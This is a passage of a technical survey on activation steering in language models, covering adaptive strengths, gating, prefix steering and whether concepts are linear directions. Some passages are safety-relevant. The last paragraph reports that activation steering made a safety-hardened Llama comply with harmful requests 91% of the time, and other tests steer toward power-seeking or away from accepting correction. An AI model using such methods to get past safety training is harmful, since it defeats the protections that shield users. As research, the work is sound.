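where λ is the overall strength. A token that looks toxic receives almost the full λv, and a token that looks harmless receives almost nothing.

Like the gate, In-Distribution Steering sets a coefficient for each token, but it bases the coefficient on how far the token's activation can move within the usual range rather than on whether the token needs steering.

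Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the constant baseline fairly by sweeping λ from 0 to 10 with and without the gate and comparing the whole trade-off curves. They also compared the lowest toxicity each method reached while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table shows these results as percentages. LinEAS is a relative of Linear-AcT that learns its changes for all layers together.

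| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, constant | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, gated | Gemma 2 2B, constant | Gemma 2 2B, gated | Qwen 2.5 7B, constant | Qwen 2.5 7B, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | – | 18.5 | – | 29.4 | – |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 13.7 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.2 | 9.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 16.5 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 15.6 | 12.8 |

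The gate helped in all nine comparisons. But both quality limits are measured on neutral text, which the gate mostly leaves unsteered, so they allow a larger λ without testing its effect on answers steered at full strength. An example with bananas in place of toxic content suggests that this λ can damage such answers considerably. With constant steering at λ = 1, a fairy-tale opening continued as a passage about programming. With the gate and λ = 2, the same opening continued as a fairy tale, but a story about a monkey eating bananas turned into nonsense about numbered files.

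Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, use a similar measurement to make answers more truthful. Their method, ACT, steers selected attention heads. For each head, a probe estimates p, the probability that the current activation belongs to a truthful answer, and the coefficient is

α(1 − p + β)

With ACT's main settings of α = 12 and β = 0, an activation with p = 0.9 gets a coefficient of 1.2, and one with p = 0.2 gets 9.6. ACT also sorts the training questions into three clusters and makes a separate steering vector from each.

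A test on LLaMA-7B separates the two ideas. The score combines truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA, as in the tests of Inference-Time Intervention:

| Steering | Constant strength | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per head | 27.6% | 29.7% |
| Several vectors per head | 40.4% | 42.3% |

Without steering, the score was 23.1%. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for the single constant vector, so it was a serious baseline. Adapting the strength added about 2 points and using several vectors added about 13, so most of ACT's improvement comes from better directions.

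Other adaptive rules make the largest changes where an activation is already strong, whereas ACT adds what seems to be missing. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects at most 100 individual entries of the activations and multiplies each by 1 + γ. The value of γ depends on how consistently the entry differs between good and bad answers, and it is negative for entries that are lower in good answers. With γ = 0.5, an entry of 4 rises by 2, while an entry of 0.4 rises by 0.2.

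### Leaving unfamiliar prompts alone

A classifier can be unreliable on text unlike its training examples. For example, a mathematics question may happen to look untruthful along the steering direction and be steered strongly needlessly. COBRAS, the conditional bridge method, therefore multiplies the steering strength by two factors.

The alignment factor depends on the current activation's angle φ with the desired direction:

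1 / (1 + exp(2κ cos φ))

where κ controls how sharply the factor changes. With κ = 5, a cosine of −0.2 gives 0.88 and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.12. Activations that already point the right way therefore move less.

The support gate depends on distance from the data used to build the method. At the last prompt token, the method scores how close the activation lies to the desired and undesired examples. It compares this score with those of a set of reference prompts, and r is the share of reference prompts that lie closer to the examples. The factor is

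min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

where the user chooses p. If p = 0.9, a prompt less familiar than 95% of the reference prompts receives half the usual strength, and one less familiar than all of them receives none. The method calculates this factor once per prompt and the alignment factor again for each token.

The paper also tests a simpler gate that uses the distance to the nearest undesired examples and works with other steering methods. It added this gate to four methods fitted on TruthfulQA, all on Llama 3.1 8B. With the gate, accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, stayed close to the unsteered model's. The combined score for truthfulness and informativeness was 1.8 to 4.5 points lower than without the gate, presumably because the gate also weakened steering on some questions that needed it.

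This test isolates the effect of a gate. In the same model, COBRAS scored 68.1% and Contrastive Activation Addition without such a gate scored 61.0%, but that difference can't be attributed to the gate alone because COBRAS also computes a new steering direction for each activation. A weakness of support gates is that they leave every unfamiliar prompt unsteered, so the model could receive no correction on a new kind of misleading question.

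### Measuring the change in the next token

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, set the strength by how much steering would change the next token. At every step, they run the model once without steering and once with a coefficient of 2. They keep only the most likely tokens from the two runs and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The coefficient for that step is then

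min(Σ p(z) log(p(z) / q(z)), 2)

where p(z) and q(z) are the unsteered and steered probabilities of token z. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose someone steers a model toward Italian and only two tokens matter, one English and one Italian. At the start of the answer, their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 without steering and 0.2 and 0.8 with it. The divergence is 1.15, so the coefficient is 1.15. After a few Italian words, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95 without steering and 0.02 and 0.98 with it. The divergence is now 0.02, so steering almost stops.

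Scalena and colleagues tested this rule on Mistral 7B with pairs of goals, such as answering informally and in a chosen language. They compared it with a constant strength, a strength that falls steadily to zero, and steering only the first token, using the best strength for each. In most cases, the dynamic rule gave the best trade-off between meeting the goals and keeping perplexity low. Its coefficient usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens.

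The rule needs extra runs of the model for every token, and it still depends on the length of the steering vector. It uses a divergence directly as the coefficient, which works only if coefficients between 0 and 2 suit that vector. A vector ten times as long would need a different cap and a different conversion from divergence to coefficient.

### Steering only the start of the response

If most of the steering happens in the first few tokens, a simpler rule is to steer only those tokens, which Zhu and Zhu call Prefix Steering. They steer either the last prompt token alone or five tokens starting there. The effect can persist because later tokens can still attend to the changed activations, and because the first words become part of the text that the model continues. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse a request for instructions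 to make a drug.

One study tested steering on four Qwen and OLMo models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, targeting safety, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering the whole response, and reduced accuracy less. The effect on the answer's format lasted through a passage of reasoning, so it wasn't limited to the opening words. Steering the whole response gave stronger control in some cases.

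A larger strength can partly make up for fewer steered tokens. For one attention head, Zhu and Zhu derive that adding λv at several positions has approximately the same effect as adding βv at one of them, where

β = λ · (total attention to all the steered positions) / (attention to that one position)

If a later token attends equally to four steered tokens, a strength of 0.1 on each corresponds to 0.4 on one. Of the strengths tested in OLMo 3 7B, the one predicted by this formula most closely matched the effect of steering 128 tokens. The formula concerns the output of attention, so it can't be used to find the strength that produces the best behaviour.

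Decay schedules reduce the strength gradually instead. With t counting tokens from the end of the prompt, the coefficient under linear and exponential decay is

c₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0) and c₀ · exp(−t/τ)

where c₀ is the initial strength and K and τ set the speed. With τ = 128, the value Zhu and Zhu used, 37% of the initial strength remains after 128 tokens and 2% after 512. In OLMo 3 7B, decay schedules, ACT's rule and Dynamic Activation Composition sometimes gave more control than Prefix Steering, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy.

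The baselines in these comparisons were not well tuned. Additive steering was tested only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average residual norm, which skips the values around 0.6 that worked best for many concepts in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. This gap could hurt steering throughout the text more than Prefix Steering, since a strength of 1 may be tolerable when applied to one token but destructive when applied to hundreds. The two adaptive rules also used constants from their original papers, which had steered attention heads in other models.

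Steering only the first token fails for some goals. When Scalena and colleagues steered Mistral toward Italian on the first token alone, it began an answer with "Due", the Italian for "two", and continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Such a brief intervention works only if the resulting text or activations keep the model's later output on target.

### Copying the strengths that a prompt produces

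An instruction in the prompt also changes the activations of later tokens, and *Steer Like the LLM* uses these changes as a guide to steering strength. The method has the model answer with an instruction such as "be sycophantic", then runs it on the same answer without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token measures the instruction's effect there. This difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, so adding the same vector at every token imitates the instruction poorly.

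The paper trains a simple rule to predict this pattern:

h → h + α · max(w · h + b, 0) · v

The rule learns w, b and the steering vector v together, by making the steered activations match those produced by the instruction. The user sets only the overall strength α. As a baseline, the paper trains a constant steering vector in the same way, which isolates the benefit of varying the strength. It then searches for the α at which each method reaches a coherence of 80 out of 100. These are the average scores for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas:

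| Model | One layer, constant | One layer, varying | All layers, constant | All layers, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.8 |

Varying the strength added 10 to 12 points when steering one layer and almost nothing when steering all layers. Scores near 100 leave little room for improvement, but the pattern was similar at the higher level of coherence that ordinary prompting produces, where the gain was 9 to 25 points with one layer and between −3 and 5 points with all layers.

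A measurement of the activations suggests why. In the steered layer, a constant vector left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but later layers partly corrected this. With a constant vector at every layer, the activations ended up close to the prompted ones, apparently because the model shifted the effect to the appropriate tokens.

On the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, where the strength is chosen for each method and concept, the rule that varies the strength scored higher in six of eight comparisons with a constant trained in the same way. The differences ranged from −0.10 to +0.11 on a 0-to-2 scale.

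The largest reported gain comes from a test on IFEval formatting instructions, where the paper fixed α at 1 for both methods instead of tuning the constant. With one steered layer, four models followed 55% to 66% of instructions under the varying rule and 11% to 19% under the constant. In three of the models, the constant left accuracy within 2 points of the unsteered model's and barely changed coherence. A constant of 1 was therefore probably too weak, and a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

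## What does overshooting show about the assumption that concepts are linear directions?

Overshooting is weak evidence against linear concepts, because a model whose concepts were exactly linear would also break down under large interventions. It is mainly evidence against the narrower claim that later layers keep responding in proportion to the size of the intervention. Tests within the natural range are more informative, and they show that some concepts follow curves through activation space and that the best steering direction can depend on the input.

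### Four claims behind the word "linear"

Researchers who call a concept such as anger linear may be making any of four claims. Braun treats linearity, universality and scalability as separate assumptions, and notes that an activation's position along the steering vector has a clear meaning only if all three hold.

| Claim | Example | Does collapse at large sizes count against it? |
|---|---|---|
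| The concept has a direction | Adding the vector makes angry text more likely | Hardly, because exactly linear concepts also lead to collapse |
| Distance along the direction means intensity | Furious text has a larger projection than irritated text | Only beyond the natural range |
| Later layers respond in proportion | Doubling the vector doubles its effect on the log-odds of angry words | Yes, if the effect levels off, but repetition alone is not enough |
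| One direction serves for all inputs | The same vector works for an email and a poem | Not by itself |

All four claims hold in the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues solved, yet that model still repeats one word when the coefficient is large. The repetition starts at a smaller coefficient in some contexts than in others, only because they start with different probabilities. In a real transformer, normalization eventually makes the log-odds level off, so they stop changing in proportion to the coefficient, but this would happen however the model stored its concepts.

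### Straight and curved paths

An experimenter can rule out extreme size as the cause of a failure by steering only between two activations that the model produces by itself. Steering can still fail, as with the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. If every day lies at distance 1 from the centre, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday lies only 0.22 from the centre, where there is no day. Adding half of the steering vector to Monday therefore does not produce a day in between, even though adding all of it produces Thursday.

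Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They asked the model which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about days, months, letters and people's ages. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers at each step.

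To measure how natural these outputs were, they fitted a second curve, through the output distributions that the model produces without steering. The distance between a steered distribution p and a natural one q is

−log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

where the sum runs over the possible answers, plus one category for all other tokens. The distance is zero if the distributions are identical. If half of p's probability goes to answers that q rules out and the rest matches q, it is 0.35. Wurgaft and colleagues took the distance to the nearest natural distribution and added it up along the path, so a lower total means a more natural path. They also checked how well distances between activations, measured straight or along the curve, correlated with distances between the corresponding outputs.

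| Task | Unnaturalness, straight | Unnaturalness, curved | Correlation, straight | Correlation, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

The curved path was 2.6 to 3 times as natural on every task. These ratios are safer to use than the totals. If the total of 5.21 were an average distance, it would mean almost no overlap with natural outputs, which is implausible for a path that moved smoothly from one age to the next.

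Probability shifted from one answer to the next in order along the curve, but on the straight path it jumped between answers that are not neighbours. Near the midpoint of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found were much closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was, although the match was weaker for ages than for the other tasks.

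For these concepts, the results are evidence against a single direction whose length represents intensity, since no one vector means "later in the week" for every day. The results don't show that the information is spread over the whole activation, because a circle still fits in a plane. They also show the opposite of overshooting, since the straight path is least natural partway along and reaches another natural activation at full length.

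Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that steering in general causes incoherence and side effects because it moves activations in a straight line, while the representations of concepts are curved. Their experiments don't establish this, because they measure only the next token, on tasks with a known set of ordered answers. The researchers leave concepts such as refusal and flattery to future work.

It is also unclear which curve a steering method should follow. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) used the same four tasks but learned the geometry from differences between the model's outputs, without labelled prompts or a specified order for the answers. Its paths were more natural on weekdays and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but less natural on letters and ages. The comparison is uneven because this method replaced the whole activation of 4,096 entries, while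 the straight paths and fitted curves changed only a 64-dimensional part of it. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a useful low-dimensional approximation exists, not that activations lie on a smooth surface.

### A distribution that widens on the way

Steering can also change a property that nobody meant to change. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number matched the distribution the list was drawn from. They collected final-layer activations for lists with means of 300 and 700, all with a standard deviation of 100. Adding half the difference between the two average activations should move a prediction from 300 to 500.

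The mean reached 500, but the predicted distribution became much wider. Steering along the curve through the activations for intermediate means kept the distribution's width much closer to the original.

This distortion can occur even if the logits respond linearly to the steering vector. Averaging the log-probabilities of two exact bell curves with means of 300 and 700 gives another exact bell curve, with a mean of 500 and the same width. But if the model also spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the 1,000 possible numbers, 300 becomes 39% as likely as 500 at the halfway point, instead of 14%. A small departure from a bell curve in the tails can therefore widen the result a great deal. The experiment is evidence against treating half a steering vector as a change in the mean alone, but it is weaker evidence about whether the final step from activations to logits is linear.

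The model's representation of the mean did have useful local directions. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs of means, but was less accurate on pairs further away. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the concept with a family of probes, each suited to one part of the curve.

Curvature can contribute to overshooting, because a straight step moves away from a curve faster as it gets longer. On a circle with a radius of 10, a step of length 1 along the tangent ends 0.05 outside the circle, a step of 2 ends 0.20 outside, and a step of 10 ends 4.1 outside. Doubling a small step roughly quadruples its final distance from the circle. The loss in the simplified linear model grows in the same way, so we can't tell from a rapid increase in damage which of the two is the cause.

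### Does one direction serve for all inputs?

A single steering vector works best if the direction from activations without a concept to activations with it is the same everywhere. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Curveball Steering* that this direction varies. They grouped the activations of Llama 3.2 1B on answers that resist correction, and computed a separate steering vector from each group to the matching answers that accept correction. These local vectors pointed in noticeably different directions from the overall vector and fell into two clusters.

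Their steering method therefore adapts the direction and length of each step to the starting activation. It maps the activation into a space whose coordinates include products of the original entries, takes a straight step there, and maps the result back, which makes the step curved in the model's activation space. Any part of the activation that the mapping fails to capture is added back unchanged.

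The table shows the largest gains over the unsteered model. The first four rows give the increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer, in percentage points, and the others give the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

| Target | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
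| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball beat straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On open-ended text, straight steering won three of four comparisons in Llama, while in Phi it won one, lost two and tied one. Straight steering hardly affected Phi's multiple-choice answers but raised its open-ended scores by 61 to 90 points, so the strengths used for the multiple-choice questions may have been too small.

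The evidence that local directions differ comes from the behaviour for which straight steering did better in Llama. Directions can therefore differ between regions without making a single vector the worse choice. Vectors from smaller groups of examples are also noisier, and that noise alone makes them differ from the overall vector.

Raval and colleagues also measured curvature directly. They trained networks to compress activations into short codes, then divided the length of the shortest path through the learned geometry by the straight-line distance between the codes. The ratio was often well above 1, which they take as evidence against a linear space. But the ratio as defined also depends on scale. If decoding doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 even for flat data.

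Steering is also less reliable when the activation differences used to build the steering vector point in more varied directions. Braun compared each behaviour's steering vector with the individual differences that it averages. The more their directions vary, the more they cancel and the shorter the vector becomes. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long. The average cosine between the differences and the steering vector, weighted by the length of each difference, was therefore about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest.

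Relative to their average, the lengths varied by a similar amount for all the behaviours. The difficulty therefore came mainly from the direction, not from choosing one size for differences of varying size, so a better coefficient would not fix it.

Poor agreement between the differences is a warning sign of unreliable steering, but it hasn't been shown to cause it. When Braun added instructions or examples to the prompts used to make the vectors, the differences agreed much better, but steering did not become more reliable. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well on average, and on mostly the same behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has a single direction.

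Braun also found that other linear classifiers could fully separate the two kinds of answer, even when steering worked badly for the behaviour. This does not mean that a better steering vector exists, because a linear classifier can separate 1,000 training activations of 4,096 entries each under almost any labelling.

### Do later layers respond in proportion?

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives an accurate log-odds formula, which suggests that steering effects sometimes grow linearly with the coefficient over a limited range. But experiments that alter a single activation show that very small changes can have almost no effect.

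Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied these "activation plateaus" in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activation of a prompt's last token, usually at layer 2, towards a chosen direction without changing its length, as slerp does. They then measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. It hardly moved at small angles, then moved quickly at larger ones. Because the rotation kept the length fixed, a longer activation can't explain either the plateau or the rise after it.

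The directions included differences of means for concepts such as wealth and gender, as well as random directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared the angle needed to leave the plateau along one direction with the angle needed along a mixture of two. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles for the separate directions, and φ sets the mixture, the angle θ for the mixture follows

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

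With p = 2, the model responds equally to the two directions and to their mixtures. With a larger p, it responds more to the pure directions. The value of p was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for concept directions. SAE directions, tested only in Gemma 2 9B, also gave a value above 2.

The effect is consistent but small. If both concepts have the same threshold and the mixture is even, p = 2.3 means sin θ has to be only about 5% larger for the mixture than for either concept alone.

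The experiment supports the claim that concepts have directions, but it is evidence against the model's response being strictly proportional to the size of the intervention. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer an explanation for both. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, the features must overlap, and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. The model can remove that noise by suppressing small disturbances, but it must still let real features through.

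Changes of equal size in different directions can also have very unequal effects. By one measure of output change, the most responsive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive ones. This is another reason why a relative strength that suits one steering vector may do nothing with another.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that when activations after the first layer were moved from those of one prompt to those of another, the output stayed nearly constant within a region and changed sharply at its boundary. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. The sudden jumps between weekdays on the straight path may be a related effect, although Wurgaft and colleagues intervened much closer to the output.

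Later layers can also remove part of a steering vector. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) followed an injected vector through the model and found that its projection on the original direction shrank roughly exponentially from layer to layer. The activation also became more similar to the unsteered one. That similarity alone would be weak evidence of removal, because the residual stream normally grows and makes any fixed addition relatively smaller. But the shrinking projection means later layers added something in the opposite direction.

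This could produce a threshold in ordinary steering. Normalization limits how much each layer can add, so later layers may be able to cancel a small steering vector but not a large one. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers follow the change, so the plateau should be weaker when steering at a middle layer than in these experiments, which made the change at layer 2. A steering vector may still be good even if the smallest coefficients in a sweep have no effect.

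### Activations that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost every steering intervention, whatever its size, creates activations that no text could have produced. This property therefore cannot by itself explain why large interventions fail.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on the length of its input, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. These prompts produce a finite set of points in a continuous space of activations. A prompt can reproduce a steered activation only if that activation lands exactly on one of these points.

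A steering vector made from the model's own activations is not random, so the proof has to rule out a systematic match between steered and natural activations. For any two prompts, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other. This distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which the distance is not zero. The sets for finitely many pairs of prompts still have no volume when combined, so a model with randomly chosen initial weights has no match with probability 1. For trained models, the proof relies on earlier work on activations from different prompts, which found that training preserves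 this kind of property.

The theorem covers difference-of-means vectors computed from at least two examples of each kind. Another theorem shows that if a vector is chosen to match a natural activation at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

The proof does not depend on the coefficient being large, so a coefficient of 0.001 makes an activation unreachable just as surely as one of 1,000. Unreachability therefore cannot by itself explain why small interventions work and large ones fail, but distance from natural activations can. At the steered layer, the first steered token's activation lies exactly |α| · ‖v‖ from its natural value, so a small enough coefficient always keeps it close to an activation the model produces without steering. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered activations are to natural ones for future work. The theorem assumes exact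 real numbers, whereas computers round them.

The experiments used refusal and "evil" vectors in three models with up to about 1 billion parameters. An algorithm that tries every token in turn recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but always failed at the first token when the activations were steered. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt, even at high coefficients. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them closer to those of a different one.

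Similar behaviour can also come from different activations. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answers to harmful requests in Llama 3.2 1B's prompt. With more examples, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from those that steering had produced. This is evidence that steering and successful prompting put the model in different states, although the experiment covered only one kind of prompt.

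### What does an intervention at ten times the maximum prove?

Overshooting shows how the later layers respond to a very large amount of a direction. When Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction can cause the model to write about the bridge, but not what the feature contributes at its usual activations.

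*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, argues that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's name fits only its strongest activations, and compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Anthropic's ratings show that the text at a median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates from a graph that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations are strong enough to justify the name.

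A feature's weak responses to unrelated text matter more for detecting a concept than for steering toward it, because steering can set the activation as high as needed. Someone who wants to shut down a system whenever a "code error" feature becomes active would get many false alarms, because the feature also responds weakly to text without errors. Raising the threshold would remove false alarms but miss some real errors.

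Templeton and colleagues relied on strong activations because the feature's meaning was clearest there, and they acknowledged that weak ones were less specific. A commenter on the post, who had also worked on SAEs, partly defends this emphasis. Removing a feature's small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing its large ones, so the commenter suggests weighting each activation by its size. For example, if a feature is active at a strength of 1 on 900 unrelated tokens and 20 on 100 tokens about the bridge, only 10% of the active tokens concern the bridge, but they account for 69% of the total activation.

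The weak activations still matter after weighting. The commenter points out that removing them does some harm and that the model may use them in other computations. A concept could also be spread over weak activations of several features whose names don't suggest it.

Very strong steering can also mislead us about what a direction does at ordinary strengths. In the earlier three-token example, token B was more likely than token C at a coefficient of 1, but C dominated at 5. Someone who saw only the stronger setting would name the direction after C. Similarly, if steering at ten times a feature's maximum activation produces nonsense, the feature may still have a consistent meaning within its natural range.

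A better test of the feature's name would use its typical activations. Researchers could remove the feature on ordinary text where it is weakly active and see which predictions change, then add it in small steps and check whether the same kind of content appears. Repeating both steps with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the change comes from the size of the intervention alone.

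The difference between what a model can do under intervention and what it does with ordinary input also matters for safety tests. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand harmful changes to its activations. Steering made it comply with harmful requests 91% of the time, while forcing its answer to begin with "Here" never did. The steering result shows what someone with access to the activations could do, but not that a user could get the same behaviour with text.
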